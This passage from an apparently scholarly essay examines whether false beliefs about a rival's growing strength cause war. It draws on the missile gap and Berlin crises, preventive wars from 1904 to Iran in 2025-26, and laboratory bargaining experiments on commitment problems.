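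*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that better intelligence could have delayed the missile build-up. This may be true of the late 1950s, but it is harder to believe of 1961, because McNamara recommended most of the force after the better intelligence had arrived. The false gap probably sped up the Polaris programme and made a small Minuteman force politically awkward, but it cannot explain the whole build-up.

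The effect of the bomber gap is even harder to isolate. In 1961 the Air Force had 555 B-52 heavy bombers, while the Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers and tankers. But American deterrence rested almost entirely on bombers, which was enough reason to build many of them even if no one had believed in a gap.

### What the bluff won in Berlin

Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than that "Americans believed in our power", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A weak state has an incentive to misrepresent its strength because it should be able to demand more if it passes for a strong one, and Khrushchev seemed to do so. In November 1958 he told the United States, Britain and France that they could sign a peace treaty for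 the whole of Germany, or he would sign one with East Germany alone. A separate treaty would threaten their position in West Berlin, which was deep inside East German territory.

The Soviet archives suggest other motives for the ultimatum. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, finds that Khrushchev feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and that East Germany would keep losing skilled workers through the open border in Berlin. He also wanted to look firm to his Chinese allies. Zubok calls the ultimatum ninety percent improvisation. The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who interviewed Khrushchev shortly before it, found him worried about a repeat of the 1930s rather than confident that he had the upper hand.

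Soviet missiles may still have helped cause the crisis indirectly. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, point out that NATO decided in December 1957 to station nuclear-armed missiles in Europe, partly in response to that year's Soviet rocket tests. The prospect of such missiles on German soil alarmed Moscow. If so, the tests, which showed real Soviet strength, had helped provoke the threat that Khrushchev was trying to remove.

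The timing of Khrushchev's demands also fits the bluffing theory poorly. American alarm about the missile gap was high in 1959 and 1960, so if he was exploiting it, he should have pressed hardest then. Instead he put off his deadline after visiting Eisenhower in September 1959, and he did not act against West Berlin when the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960. He renewed the ultimatum in June 1961, when American leaders had stopped believing in the gap. By then he had some real successes to encourage him, including a test of an improved ICBM and the first manned space flight, but he also had a refugee crisis that he could not ignore.

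Khrushchev never got the treaty he wanted. In August 1961 the East Germans began to build the Berlin Wall, which stopped the refugees and left the Western powers in West Berlin. Zubok notes that Kennedy had offered in June to keep the status quo, and that Khrushchev had refused. Three years of threats had therefore won him no Western concessions in West Berlin, even though many Americans had believed for most of that time that he had the missiles he claimed.

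The supposed Soviet lead was never expected to leave the United States helpless. In a Senate speech on August 14, 1958, John F. Kennedy warned of great danger between 1960 and 1964 but granted that the country could still devastate the Soviet Union (Kennedy 1958).

The bluff was also risky, because the United States could respond to a supposed Soviet lead by building missiles instead of making concessions. Naftali argues that Khrushchev did not understand this, and that his bluffing encouraged the Americans to make the balance worse for him. He had plenty of information about them, because William Whalen, a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, had access to the American intelligence estimates.

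### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had about 600 heavy bombers and could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. In extracts printed by Time, he said that any enemy move that led the United States to use this force would be "an act of self-destruction". He gave no figure for Soviet missiles, but made clear that Washington did not take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. Kennedy had approved the speech. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric said that one of the speech's aims was to influence the Soviets over Berlin.

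The speech cannot have forced Khrushchev to drop his Berlin deadline, because he had dropped it four days earlier, on 17 October. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, thinks Kennedy wanted to impress on Khrushchev the importance of negotiating. Khrushchev already knew that he was behind. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too and were willing to say so in public.

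Naftali believes losing his bluff pushed Khrushchev towards Cuba. He cites Soviet records in which Khrushchev told the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, that war was now possible and that the Americans would play the same game of strength he had been playing. Khrushchev then tried to frighten the United States by being active all over the world. Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration proposed telling him privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him.

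The Soviet Union also faced a real shift in military power against it. According to Weapons and Warfare, Khrushchev's advisers told him in February 1962 that a sizeable and reliable ICBM force was still years away. McNamara's plan would take the United States from 122 ICBMs and Polaris missiles in mid-1961 to 1,137 three years later. But the Soviets already had shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba.

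This makes it hard to say how much the speech mattered. Khrushchev would have faced the same imbalance if Gilpatric had not given it, and McNamara's remark to reporters in February had already revealed much of the secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead puts most weight on Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak, formed after the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and their meeting in Vienna. An interview in HistoryNet describes a plan to reveal the missiles in November 1962 and then bargain over Berlin, Laos and a nuclear test ban. Zubok denies that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to win Berlin, and notes that during the crisis he sharply rejected a suggestion to act in Berlin. But Zubok was writing in 1993, without the Presidium records, and warned that no account of Khrushchev's role could be definitive until they opened.

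The exposure of his bluff probably made Khrushchev more desperate but no more willing to fight. Tension over Berlin had begun to ease before the speech, and he still meant to get his way without war. But he had lost a cheap substitute for missiles, and he went looking for a riskier one.

### Why neither side attacked

Some people in Washington advocated preventive war before either gap. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned him. Eisenhower rejected the idea in August 1954, telling reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

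In the 1958 speech in which he warned of the missile gap, Kennedy took it for granted that the United States would not strike first. Yet the gap should have revived interest in preventive war. Americans expected a large Soviet ICBM force by 1961, but the first Soviet ICBM went on duty only in January 1960. For more than two years, the United States thought it was about to lose ground to a rival that was still weak, and a preventive attack should look most attractive in that situation.

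A state that thinks it is behind may arm instead of attacking. But the missile gap was mostly an error about the future, so how long Americans expected the danger to last probably mattered more. According to the CIA's history, the agencies thought American bases would be very exposed in mid-1961, but only briefly, because better-protected missiles were coming. In Bas and Coe's terms, the agencies expected a temporary shift, which the United States could shorten by spending money.

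Eisenhower's private doubts about the missile gap also helped keep the peace. Secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union gave him reasons for calm that he could not share, and Time's *Defense* reported that his administration publicly refused to speed up the missile programme. His doubts explain his spending better than the absence of war, since Kennedy believed in the gap and still ruled out a first strike.

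The White House considered a first strike most seriously after the supposed missile gap had disappeared. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 briefing at which Kennedy heard an assessment of plans for a surprise attack. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently thought that American missile superiority might make one possible in late 1963. In September, with Berlin still tense, White House aide Carl Kaysen completed a study of a limited strike on the few Soviet ICBMs and other military targets. The existing war plan called for thousands of nuclear weapons, and Kaysen wanted the president to have a less catastrophic option if fighting broke out. In the Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986), he defended the study by saying that the people who wrote it had never urged anyone to carry out the strike.

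Kennedy had told Congress in March that American arms would never strike the first blow, but six months later he was asking his generals whether a limited first strike was feasible. On 20 September General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and missiles, told him that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Power also doubted the new low estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Kennedy did not reply to the advice, but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. He was told five to ten minutes for fuelled missiles with alert crews, and up to three hours for missiles on routine standby. The Joint Chiefs did not take up Kaysen's plan for a limited first strike.

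The purpose was to fight a war over Berlin less disastrously, not to stop the Soviet Union from growing stronger, so none of this was preventive war. But it does show that correcting an overestimate can make an attack easier to contemplate. By the autumn of 1961 Eisenhower had left office and Kennedy knew that the United States was ahead, so neither Eisenhower's doubts nor a belief in American weakness can explain why it held back after that.

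Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. McNamara told Kennedy that a force able to disarm the Soviet Union was almost certainly out of reach, in part because the United States had no prospect of destroying Soviet missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack. But American leaders may also not have wanted a war that would kill tens of millions of people, regardless of any retaliation. Both motives were reasons not to attack in every year of the rivalry, so this case is not evidence for one over the other.

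In late October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall. Mistaken Soviet intelligence had persuaded Khrushchev that the American commander in the city was ready to storm the Wall. He decided that Kennedy was not behind the plan and contacted him, and the confrontation ended quickly. This proves that a large false gap need not lead to war, but the peaceful outcome may have been luck, and we can't infer from one case how often a leader with the same bad information would have made the same decision.

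## Wars and near-wars over a rival's expected strength

During the missile gap years, American officials expected Soviet strength to grow much faster than it did, but they did not attack. Japan in 1904, Germany in 1914, the United States in 2003 and Israel in 2025 did use force against rivals whose growing strength they feared. The questions in each case are what leaders believed about the rival's future strength, what was true, and who was hiding what. A harder question to answer is whether correct information would have left a settlement that both sides preferred to fighting.

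### Germany and the Russian army programme, 1914

For most of the decade before 1914, Germany's leaders thought Russia was weak. It had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and gone through a revolution. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wrote to his Austrian counterpart that such a good opportunity for war was unlikely to return. Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, collected German assessments of this kind, and Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021) reprints some of them. As late as October 1913, the Kaiser said that he would not have to worry about Russia for six years. He had heard secondhand that the Tsar thought war impossible for that long.

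In 1914 most German officials still had a low opinion of the Russian army, but the generals were increasingly gloomy about the future. Russia's economy was growing, and its "Great Programme" would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. In May Moltke told Gottlieb von Jagow, the secretary of state, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany would cope after that. He wanted a policy that would bring about an early war, while Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies. By his own account, Jagow refused. But in the letter of 18 July in which he predicted that Russia would make threats it would not carry out, Jagow also wrote that Russia would be able to crush Germany in a few years.

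The forecast was reasonable, since the Great Programme was real and Russia did little to hide it. French loans were paying for railways that would bring the Russian army to the German border much sooner, and Germany's war plan depended on beating France before that army was ready. Wohlforth cites a memoir in which the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, says that even with French help Russia would have been clearly inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917 or 1918. But in March 1914 he inspired an article in a St Petersburg newspaper announcing that Russia was ready for war.

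Germany's larger mistake was to overestimate its chances in a war in 1914. According to Lambi's *Epilogue*, the German army thought the Russians lacked confidence and the French had poor morale and training, and it rated its own artillery above theirs. It failed to beat France that autumn. Russia lost whole armies at Tannenberg in 1914 and Gorlice-Tarnów in 1915, but 1914-1918-online points out that it fought quite successfully for long stretches and that even these defeats did not knock it out of the war. Germany's leaders were confident about fighting now and pessimistic about the balance later, a combination Jervis thinks is the most dangerous.

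Better information about Russia's programme would only have confirmed Moltke's fears. Russia could not have credibly promised in 1914 to leave its new army idle in 1917, so the commitment problem was real. An accurate forecast of the fighting would probably have deterred Germany from going to war, but nobody had one. Germany also never tested whether Russia would accept limits on its army in exchange for something, so the lack of a settlement doesn't prove that none was possible.

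Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia explains Germany's decision to go to war. Fritz Fischer, whose books reopened the debate in Germany in the 1960s, argued that German leaders wanted a war to expand their power and had been preparing for one. His evidence includes a meeting the Kaiser held with his military chiefs in December 1912. *The War Council* (1912), published by German History in Documents and Images, records Moltke calling war inevitable and adding "the sooner, the better". The navy wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that Germany's enemies could afford to arm faster. Fischer's critics reply that little followed from the meeting. An admiral who attended wrote in his diary that the result was practically nil.

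Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but denies that this makes it chiefly responsible. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, he finds many parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders deliberately steered the July crisis towards a major war because they feared Russia's growth. John Vasquez sets a stricter test in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, requiring the preventive motive to be the primary cause and any other motives to be absent or clearly subordinate. That test is hard to meet for 1914 because Germany also wanted to rescue its only reliable ally, and Austria-Hungary had its own quarrel with Serbia.

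Fear of Russia alone does not easily explain why war came in 1914. Germany's advantage was greatest just after Russia's defeat in 1905 and still large in 1909, when Moltke thought conditions very favourable, yet Germany did not attack in either year. Fear of Russia's expected strength by 1917 can explain why German leaders accepted a great risk in July 1914, but it took the murder of the Austrian heir to produce a crisis. When Moltke (1914) pressed for rapid mobilisation on 29 July in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he was also worried about losing days to Russia, which is a motive for preemption.

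Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, starts from the paradox that all the continental great powers regarded 1914 as a favourable moment for war. If Germany's chance of winning was falling, its opponents' chance was rising, so Russia and France should have wanted to wait. Each may have had a separate reason for haste. France, for example, could be surer of Russian help in a war that began in the Balkans than in one that began on the Rhine. But if each side thought that time favoured its enemies, at least one of them was wrong, and secrecy about weapons does not explain why. Snyder takes the paradox as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory.

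### Japan and the Trans-Siberian Railway, 1904

Fearon attributed the Russo-Japanese War to Japan's hidden strength. In *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905* (2016), Philip Streich and Jack Levy argue that this is only part of the explanation, because Japan also faced a commitment problem. Russia was building up its forces in Manchuria, in north-east China, and the Trans-Siberian Railway would soon be able to supply a much larger force there. In early 1904 the line was still single-track, with a gap at Lake Baikal.

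Japan and Russia had an obvious deal available, in which Japan would recognise Russia's position in Manchuria and Russia would leave Korea to Japan. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Russo-Japanese War*, treat the failure to agree on it as a failure of rational bargaining theory, because many conditions favoured a bargain.

The commitment problem helps explain why the negotiations failed. Once Russia had a finished railway and a large army next to Korea, it could have reopened the question whenever it liked. Japan also had a recent reason to doubt Russian promises. Russia had agreed with China in 1902 to withdraw its troops from Manchuria in stages, but it stopped withdrawing them in 1903. Russia's last reply to Japan, which made some concessions, reached the Russian minister in Tokyo only after Japan had broken off relations.

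The war confirmed Japan's view of its own army and its fear that the railway would end its advantage. Japan took Port Arthur, won the battle of Mukden and destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. But by the summer of 1905 the railway had brought so many Russian troops to Manchuria that Japan, short of men and money, secretly asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate.

If Russia had known how well Japan would fight, it would probably have offered Korea earlier and with fewer conditions. That might have satisfied Japan in 1903, but it would not have stopped the railway. Russia conceded so little because it underestimated Japan's strength, and Japan stopped negotiating because it expected the railway to shift power toward Russia.

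### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it, so the power shift the agencies had predicted was not coming.

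In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that rational leaders could have made this mistake. The United States could not be sure that it would detect an Iraqi weapons programme in time. It expected to defeat a non-nuclear Iraq with little loss, as it had in 1991, but thought that a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein would be almost impossible to remove. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the Bush administration less confident that it would detect threats in time and made it fear that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists.

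This account also explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could do terrible damage to South Korea with conventional weapons, so a war would have been much more destructive. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few military options there.

The political scientist David Lake thinks the most important causes of the Iraq War lie outside bargaining theory. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argues that private information was not an important obstacle to a settlement. He says that each government deluded itself about the other, and that the theory also leaves out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, Lake accepts much of what they say about the North Korean comparison and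 the timing of the war, but he doubts that the Bush administration was uncertain at all. He writes that everyone in it was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, a model in which the attacker is unsure and weighs probabilities does not describe how the administration decided.

Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials could not rule out that Saddam was arming, but were not certain of it. The agencies' estimate partly supports each side, since its judgments were firm but it recorded a dissent. The inspections of early 2003 are harder for Debs and Monteiro to explain. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. If the administration went to war because of uncertainty, this report should have made it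 more willing to wait. Debs and Monteiro can reply that the administration also feared programmes Iraq might start later, which no inspection could exclude. But in that case hardly any evidence could have prevented the war, and the quality of American information explains less of the decision.

They also describe the invasion as an application of the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. A rational government does not need this rule, because it can weigh the possible loss by its probability. In the hidden-arming example above, D attacks when the probability that R is arming exceeds 0.4, which is the cost of a needless war (20) divided by the loss from letting R arm (50). To justify an attack at a probability of 1%, the loss would have to be 100 times the cost of the war.

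The result therefore depends heavily on what the war will cost. In late 2002 the White House budget director put the cost at $50 to $60 billion. By 2014 the Congressional Research Service counted about $815 billion, excluding later care for veterans. If a 5% chance that Iraq was arming was enough to justify an attack at the expected cost, the chance would have to be 50% at ten times that cost. Lake suspects that the administration avoided a realistic estimate because one would have weakened public support. A related difficulty, raised in Washington Monthly, is that Debs and Monteiro think strikes on Iran's nuclear sites would cost too much, yet the plan for Iraq included an occupation from the outset.

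Lake is also puzzled that Saddam did not prove he had no weapons of mass destruction once an invasion was likely. Iraq did deny having them, in a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002, but its government had lied for years and could not document everything it had destroyed. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had such weapons. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out. On this view, he had an incentive to misrepresent his strength to Iran, and the United States received the same misleading signals.

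Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, uses Iraqi records to describe behavior less deliberate than a bluff aimed at Iran. A state that has cheated must admit past violations to be believed, but each admission gives its enemies more reason for suspicion. Saddam also had trouble getting frightened subordinates to cooperate with inspectors. If he wanted Iran to believe he had the weapons, he had a reason to obstruct inspections, so better inspections alone would not have been enough. Patient inspectors could have helped him if he was instead trying and failing to prove that he had none.

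Of the wars compared here, Iraq is the one correct information would most likely have prevented. The United States had lived with Saddam for twelve years and could have continued to do so at far less cost than the war. Debs and Monteiro explain persuasively why Iraq was a more tempting target after 2001, but not why the administration discounted the inspectors and the cost of an occupation. Lake is right that these errors mattered.

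### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb differed depending on what people counted. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the agency's yardstick was enough for about nine weapons if Iran enriched it further. The American Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first device in less than a week. But Iran would also need a working explosive design to build a device, and a means of delivery to use it as a weapon. CNN reported in June that American intelligence believed Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target.

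These figures are compatible because they measure different steps, and all but the first depend on a decision that Iran had apparently not made. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had taken new steps towards a weapon and might have one within months. A few days later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

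Unlike Iraq in 2003, Iran had much of what its enemies said it had. Inspectors had measured its uranium, but they could not know Khamenei's intentions or how quickly they would learn if those changed. Even complete information about Iran's position in June 2025 would not have settled the dispute, because Iran could not bind itself never to use its stockpile for weapons. The 2015 nuclear agreement had reduced this problem by limiting the stockpile, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, which gave Iran reason to doubt American promises.

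In 2013 Debs and Monteiro opposed a strike on Iran. They thought it would be difficult and harmful, because key sites were near cities or deep underground, and that the nuclear programme would survive and perhaps intensify. Their estimate of the difficulty and harm was out of date by 2025, because Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024 and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia on which Iran relied to deter an attack. Their theory predicts that war becomes more likely as fighting becomes less difficult and harmful.

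Their doubts about what a limited strike could achieve seem to have held up better. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The attack damaged Iran's capacity to build a bomb but made its programme much harder to observe. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. The nuclear programme was only one of several reasons the two governments gave. In written testimony the following month, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June strikes. If she was right, the second war was not a response to a rapidly advancing programme.

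Archival evidence like that for 1914 or even 2003 is not yet available. Israel may have had unpublished intelligence about Iranian weapons work. On the public record, the attackers were right that Iran could move quickly, but neither American intelligence nor the IAEA had found that Iran was doing so.

### Britain and the German air force in the 1930s

Germany was a rising power with a hostile leader in the 1930s, and Britain might have fought it early. In *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), the historian Wesley Wark traces how British intelligence first underestimated German rearmament and then, from about 1936, exaggerated it, especially in air power. In 1937 British planners expected that 60 days of German bombing might kill 600,000 people. German bombing killed about 60,000 people in Britain in the whole of the Second World War.

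Germany encouraged the error. It hid its air force at first, since the Treaty of Versailles banned it, but in March 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that it had already reached parity with Britain's. In August 1938 the Germans gave the head of the French air force a staged tour, and he went home convinced that his own force could not survive a war. A month later a German air force general reported that Germany lacked the means to defeat Britain by bombing. The British did not know this when they agreed at Munich to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

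British leaders believed Germany was very strong but expected their own position to improve, so they chose to wait. Britain was building radar stations and modern fighters, of which it had only a few squadrons in 1938. On 20 September that year General Hastings Ismay, a senior defence official, advised that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. He thought Germany's lead would shrink, unlike Moltke, who had wanted war at once because his rival was growing stronger.

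Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that this was a deliberate strategy and that British leaders had few illusions about Hitler. Other historians think Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, wanted a settlement anyway and used the air estimates to defend it. The estimates can't resolve that dispute, because Chamberlain would have cited them whether he wanted peace or more time. Historians also disagree about whether the delay helped. Britain gained the fighters it needed in 1940, but Germany gained Czech tanks and factories, and its opponents lost the support of Czechoslovakia's army.

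Correct information might well have caused a war in 1938. A British government that knew London was fairly safe would have had less reason to make concessions over Czechoslovakia. Hitler might have backed down, but he was angry at losing the chance to fight. Britain's error about German strength postponed a war but did not prevent it.

### China before its first bomb

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger, and his officials discussed ways to prevent this, including air strikes and sabotage. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed these discussions in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

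American intelligence on China's nuclear programme was poor. Satellites had photographed the test site at Lop Nor, but analysts did not realise that a plant at Lanzhou was already producing enriched uranium. They expected the first Chinese device to use plutonium and thought China did not yet have enough of it. In August 1964 they judged that a test before the end of the year was unlikely, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

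With better intelligence about Lanzhou, Washington would have known that it had less time and would have had a target. The most important argument against an attack, however, was that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much. Robert Johnson, an official on the State Department's policy planning staff, reached this conclusion because he expected the United States to remain overwhelmingly stronger and China to be cautious. An attack might start a wider war and would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, while leaving open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union.

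Johnson's forecast proved largely accurate. China had built a hydrogen bomb by 1967, but for decades it kept only a small force of long-range missiles. If his superiors had believed that the bomb would let China dominate Asia, they could have used the same intelligence about dates and factories to support an attack.

### The direction of error

The cases differ in what the government that considered using force got wrong.

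| Government and rival | The rival's strength at the time | The rival's trajectory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan on Russia, 1904 | About right | About right | War |
| Germany on Russia and its allies, 1914 | Underestimated | About right | War |
| United States on Iraq, 2003 | Expected an easy victory, but underestimated later resistance | Overestimated | War |
| Israel and United States on Iran, 2025 | About right on uranium | Disputed | Strikes, then war in 2026 |
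| Britain on Germany, 1938 | Overestimated | Expected the German lead to shrink | War delayed |
| United States on China, 1964 | Underestimated nuclear progress | Expected the first test too late, but judged its effects well | No attack |

Of these cases, Iraq is the only one in which a government clearly started a war over a power shift that was not coming. Japan and Germany had good reason to expect their rivals to grow stronger, so preventive war does not require a false forecast. Attackers more often believed that they could fight now with tolerable losses. Japan was nearly right about this, while Germany in 1914 and the United States in 2003 were badly wrong. Britain in 1938 expected a war to be ruinous and waited. The United States decided against attacking China in 1964 because it judged that an attack would achieve too little for the risk.

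Iraq's expected growth in power was exaggerated, and the country looked easy to beat. In theory, this combination makes a preventive attack most tempting. But underestimates of a rival's current strength are easier to find in cases that ended in war, because fighting exposes them, as it exposed Germany's mistakes about the French and Russian armies. If the July crisis had ended peacefully, historians would know much less about those mistakes, and Moltke's confidence might look reasonable.

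Studying only cases that ended in war also makes the fear of a rising rival look more dangerous than it is. Leaders in Berlin felt that fear in 1914, but so did leaders in London in the 1930s and Washington in 1963, who decided against preventive war. Those two decisions are well known because officials seriously considered force or because a war came later. By contrast, few books about the causes of war have a chapter on how Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a preventive war.

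Larger samples can include such quiet cases, but researchers must then estimate how strong each state was. A standard data set, based on such things as population and army, gave Russia 18% of world power before 1914. Wohlforth suggests, from what governments thought at the time, that 10% would be closer, with the difference going to Germany. That change alone makes power among the great powers in 1914 more concentrated than usual, rather than unusually equal.

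## Laboratory experiments and statistical studies

In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly give some pairs of players a commitment problem and see whether they bargain differently from the others, as Reed, Clark and colleagues did in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (2016). Any difference must then come from the commitment problem or from chance. Statistical studies compare real states, but these states' power and private information were not randomly assigned, and researchers have to estimate what their leaders believed.

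### Experiments on a known power shift

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students play Fearon's model of preventive war for money. In each round, player A proposes how to divide a dollar with player B. If B refuses, each pays 20 cents and a lottery decides who gets the whole dollar, in that round and in every later one. A wins the lottery with probability 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on, and both players know this from the start. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the other half.

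When the chance of another round is 0.7, a game lasts 3.3 rounds on average. If B refuses the first offer, B has a 0.7 chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.20, or about $2.13. If B accepts, A will be strong from the second round on and will offer only 24 cents a round, the least B would take rather than fight. Even if A offers the whole first dollar, B can expect only 1 + 2.33 × 0.24, or about $1.56. B should therefore refuse every first offer. When the chance of another round is 0.3, B can expect fewer future rounds. Fighting is then worth 80 cents, and a first offer of 73 cents is enough to prevent it.

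The students' refusals shifted in the predicted direction but were far from all or nothing. In the second half of the experiment, when they knew the game, they refused 63% of first offers if the game was likely to continue and 51% if it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among offers of at least 70 cents, they refused 61% and 35%, a larger and more reliable difference. Low offers explain many of the other refusals in the shorter game. A offered only 63 cents on average, so B often had good reason to refuse.

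In many other experiments, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other for cheating. Tingley found the opposite because A would later be the stronger player, so B could not punish A then, and a longer future only gave B more to lose.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, varied the size of the power shift and several other features of the game in experiments with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A rising player makes an offer, and a declining player accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20, including any already divided.

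In the baseline, the declining player would win a fight with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to give anything in the second, so the declining player should fight. If the first-stage probability is 0.7 instead, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and the rising player can offer enough to prevent it.

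| Condition | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 57% |
| Smaller power shift (from 0.7 to 0.3) | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player can make a binding second-stage offer | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes before each round | War | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72% |

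Students who should always have fought in the baseline did so only a little more than half the time. Caution may explain some of this, because fighting meant an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5, which on average is only one token better than a guaranteed 10. It is harder to explain why so many fought when they should have kept the peace. With the smaller power shift, some had received poor offers, but a quarter of those offered all 10 tokens fought anyway, though fighting would gain them only 9 on average.

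Fighting fell only from 57% to 44% when rising players could make binding offers, which should have removed the commitment problem. In 42% of cases, the rising player promised less over the two stages than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from war. Other rising players promised more than they needed to, so on average they earned no more than in the baseline, and the declining players took the gains.

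Two minutes of free conversation halved the rate of fighting, which is puzzling because promises made in it were unenforceable. In the baseline, the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage that it was free to break, and declining players ignored these announcements, as they should in theory. In conversation, some pairs seem to have agreed on an equal split in both stages. Declining players refused an offer of 5 tokens 66% of the time in the baseline, but only 31% of the time after a chat. Abbink and colleagues conclude that diplomacy can play a decisive role between a rising and a declining power. That is a broad conclusion to draw from students who had just talked to each other and did not have to answer to generals or voters.

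The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When it rose from 1 token to 9, the share of declining players who fought fell from 72% to 27%, and few still fought in the later rounds. This fits the historical cases, in which governments that used force usually expected tolerable losses. It also fits Debs and Monteiro's explanation of why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea.

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) also finds that a commitment problem strongly raises conflict. Such results don't show that commitment problems cause more wars than private information does, because the experimenter decides how large the power shift is, how much war costs and how much each player can hide. The commitment problem will have a large effect on the same players if the shift is large and war costs little, and almost no effect if the shift is small and war costs a lot. Experiments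 can show that people respond to a mechanism, but historians and statisticians have to find out how often governments face it.

The stakes were tiny, with a fight in the Nanjing baseline costing each student about 15 US cents. Tingley defends using students by arguing that there is no clear reason why leaders should respond in the opposite direction. That is fair, but it supports only the direction of the effect. The rates of fighting cannot be used to estimate how often governments would fight.

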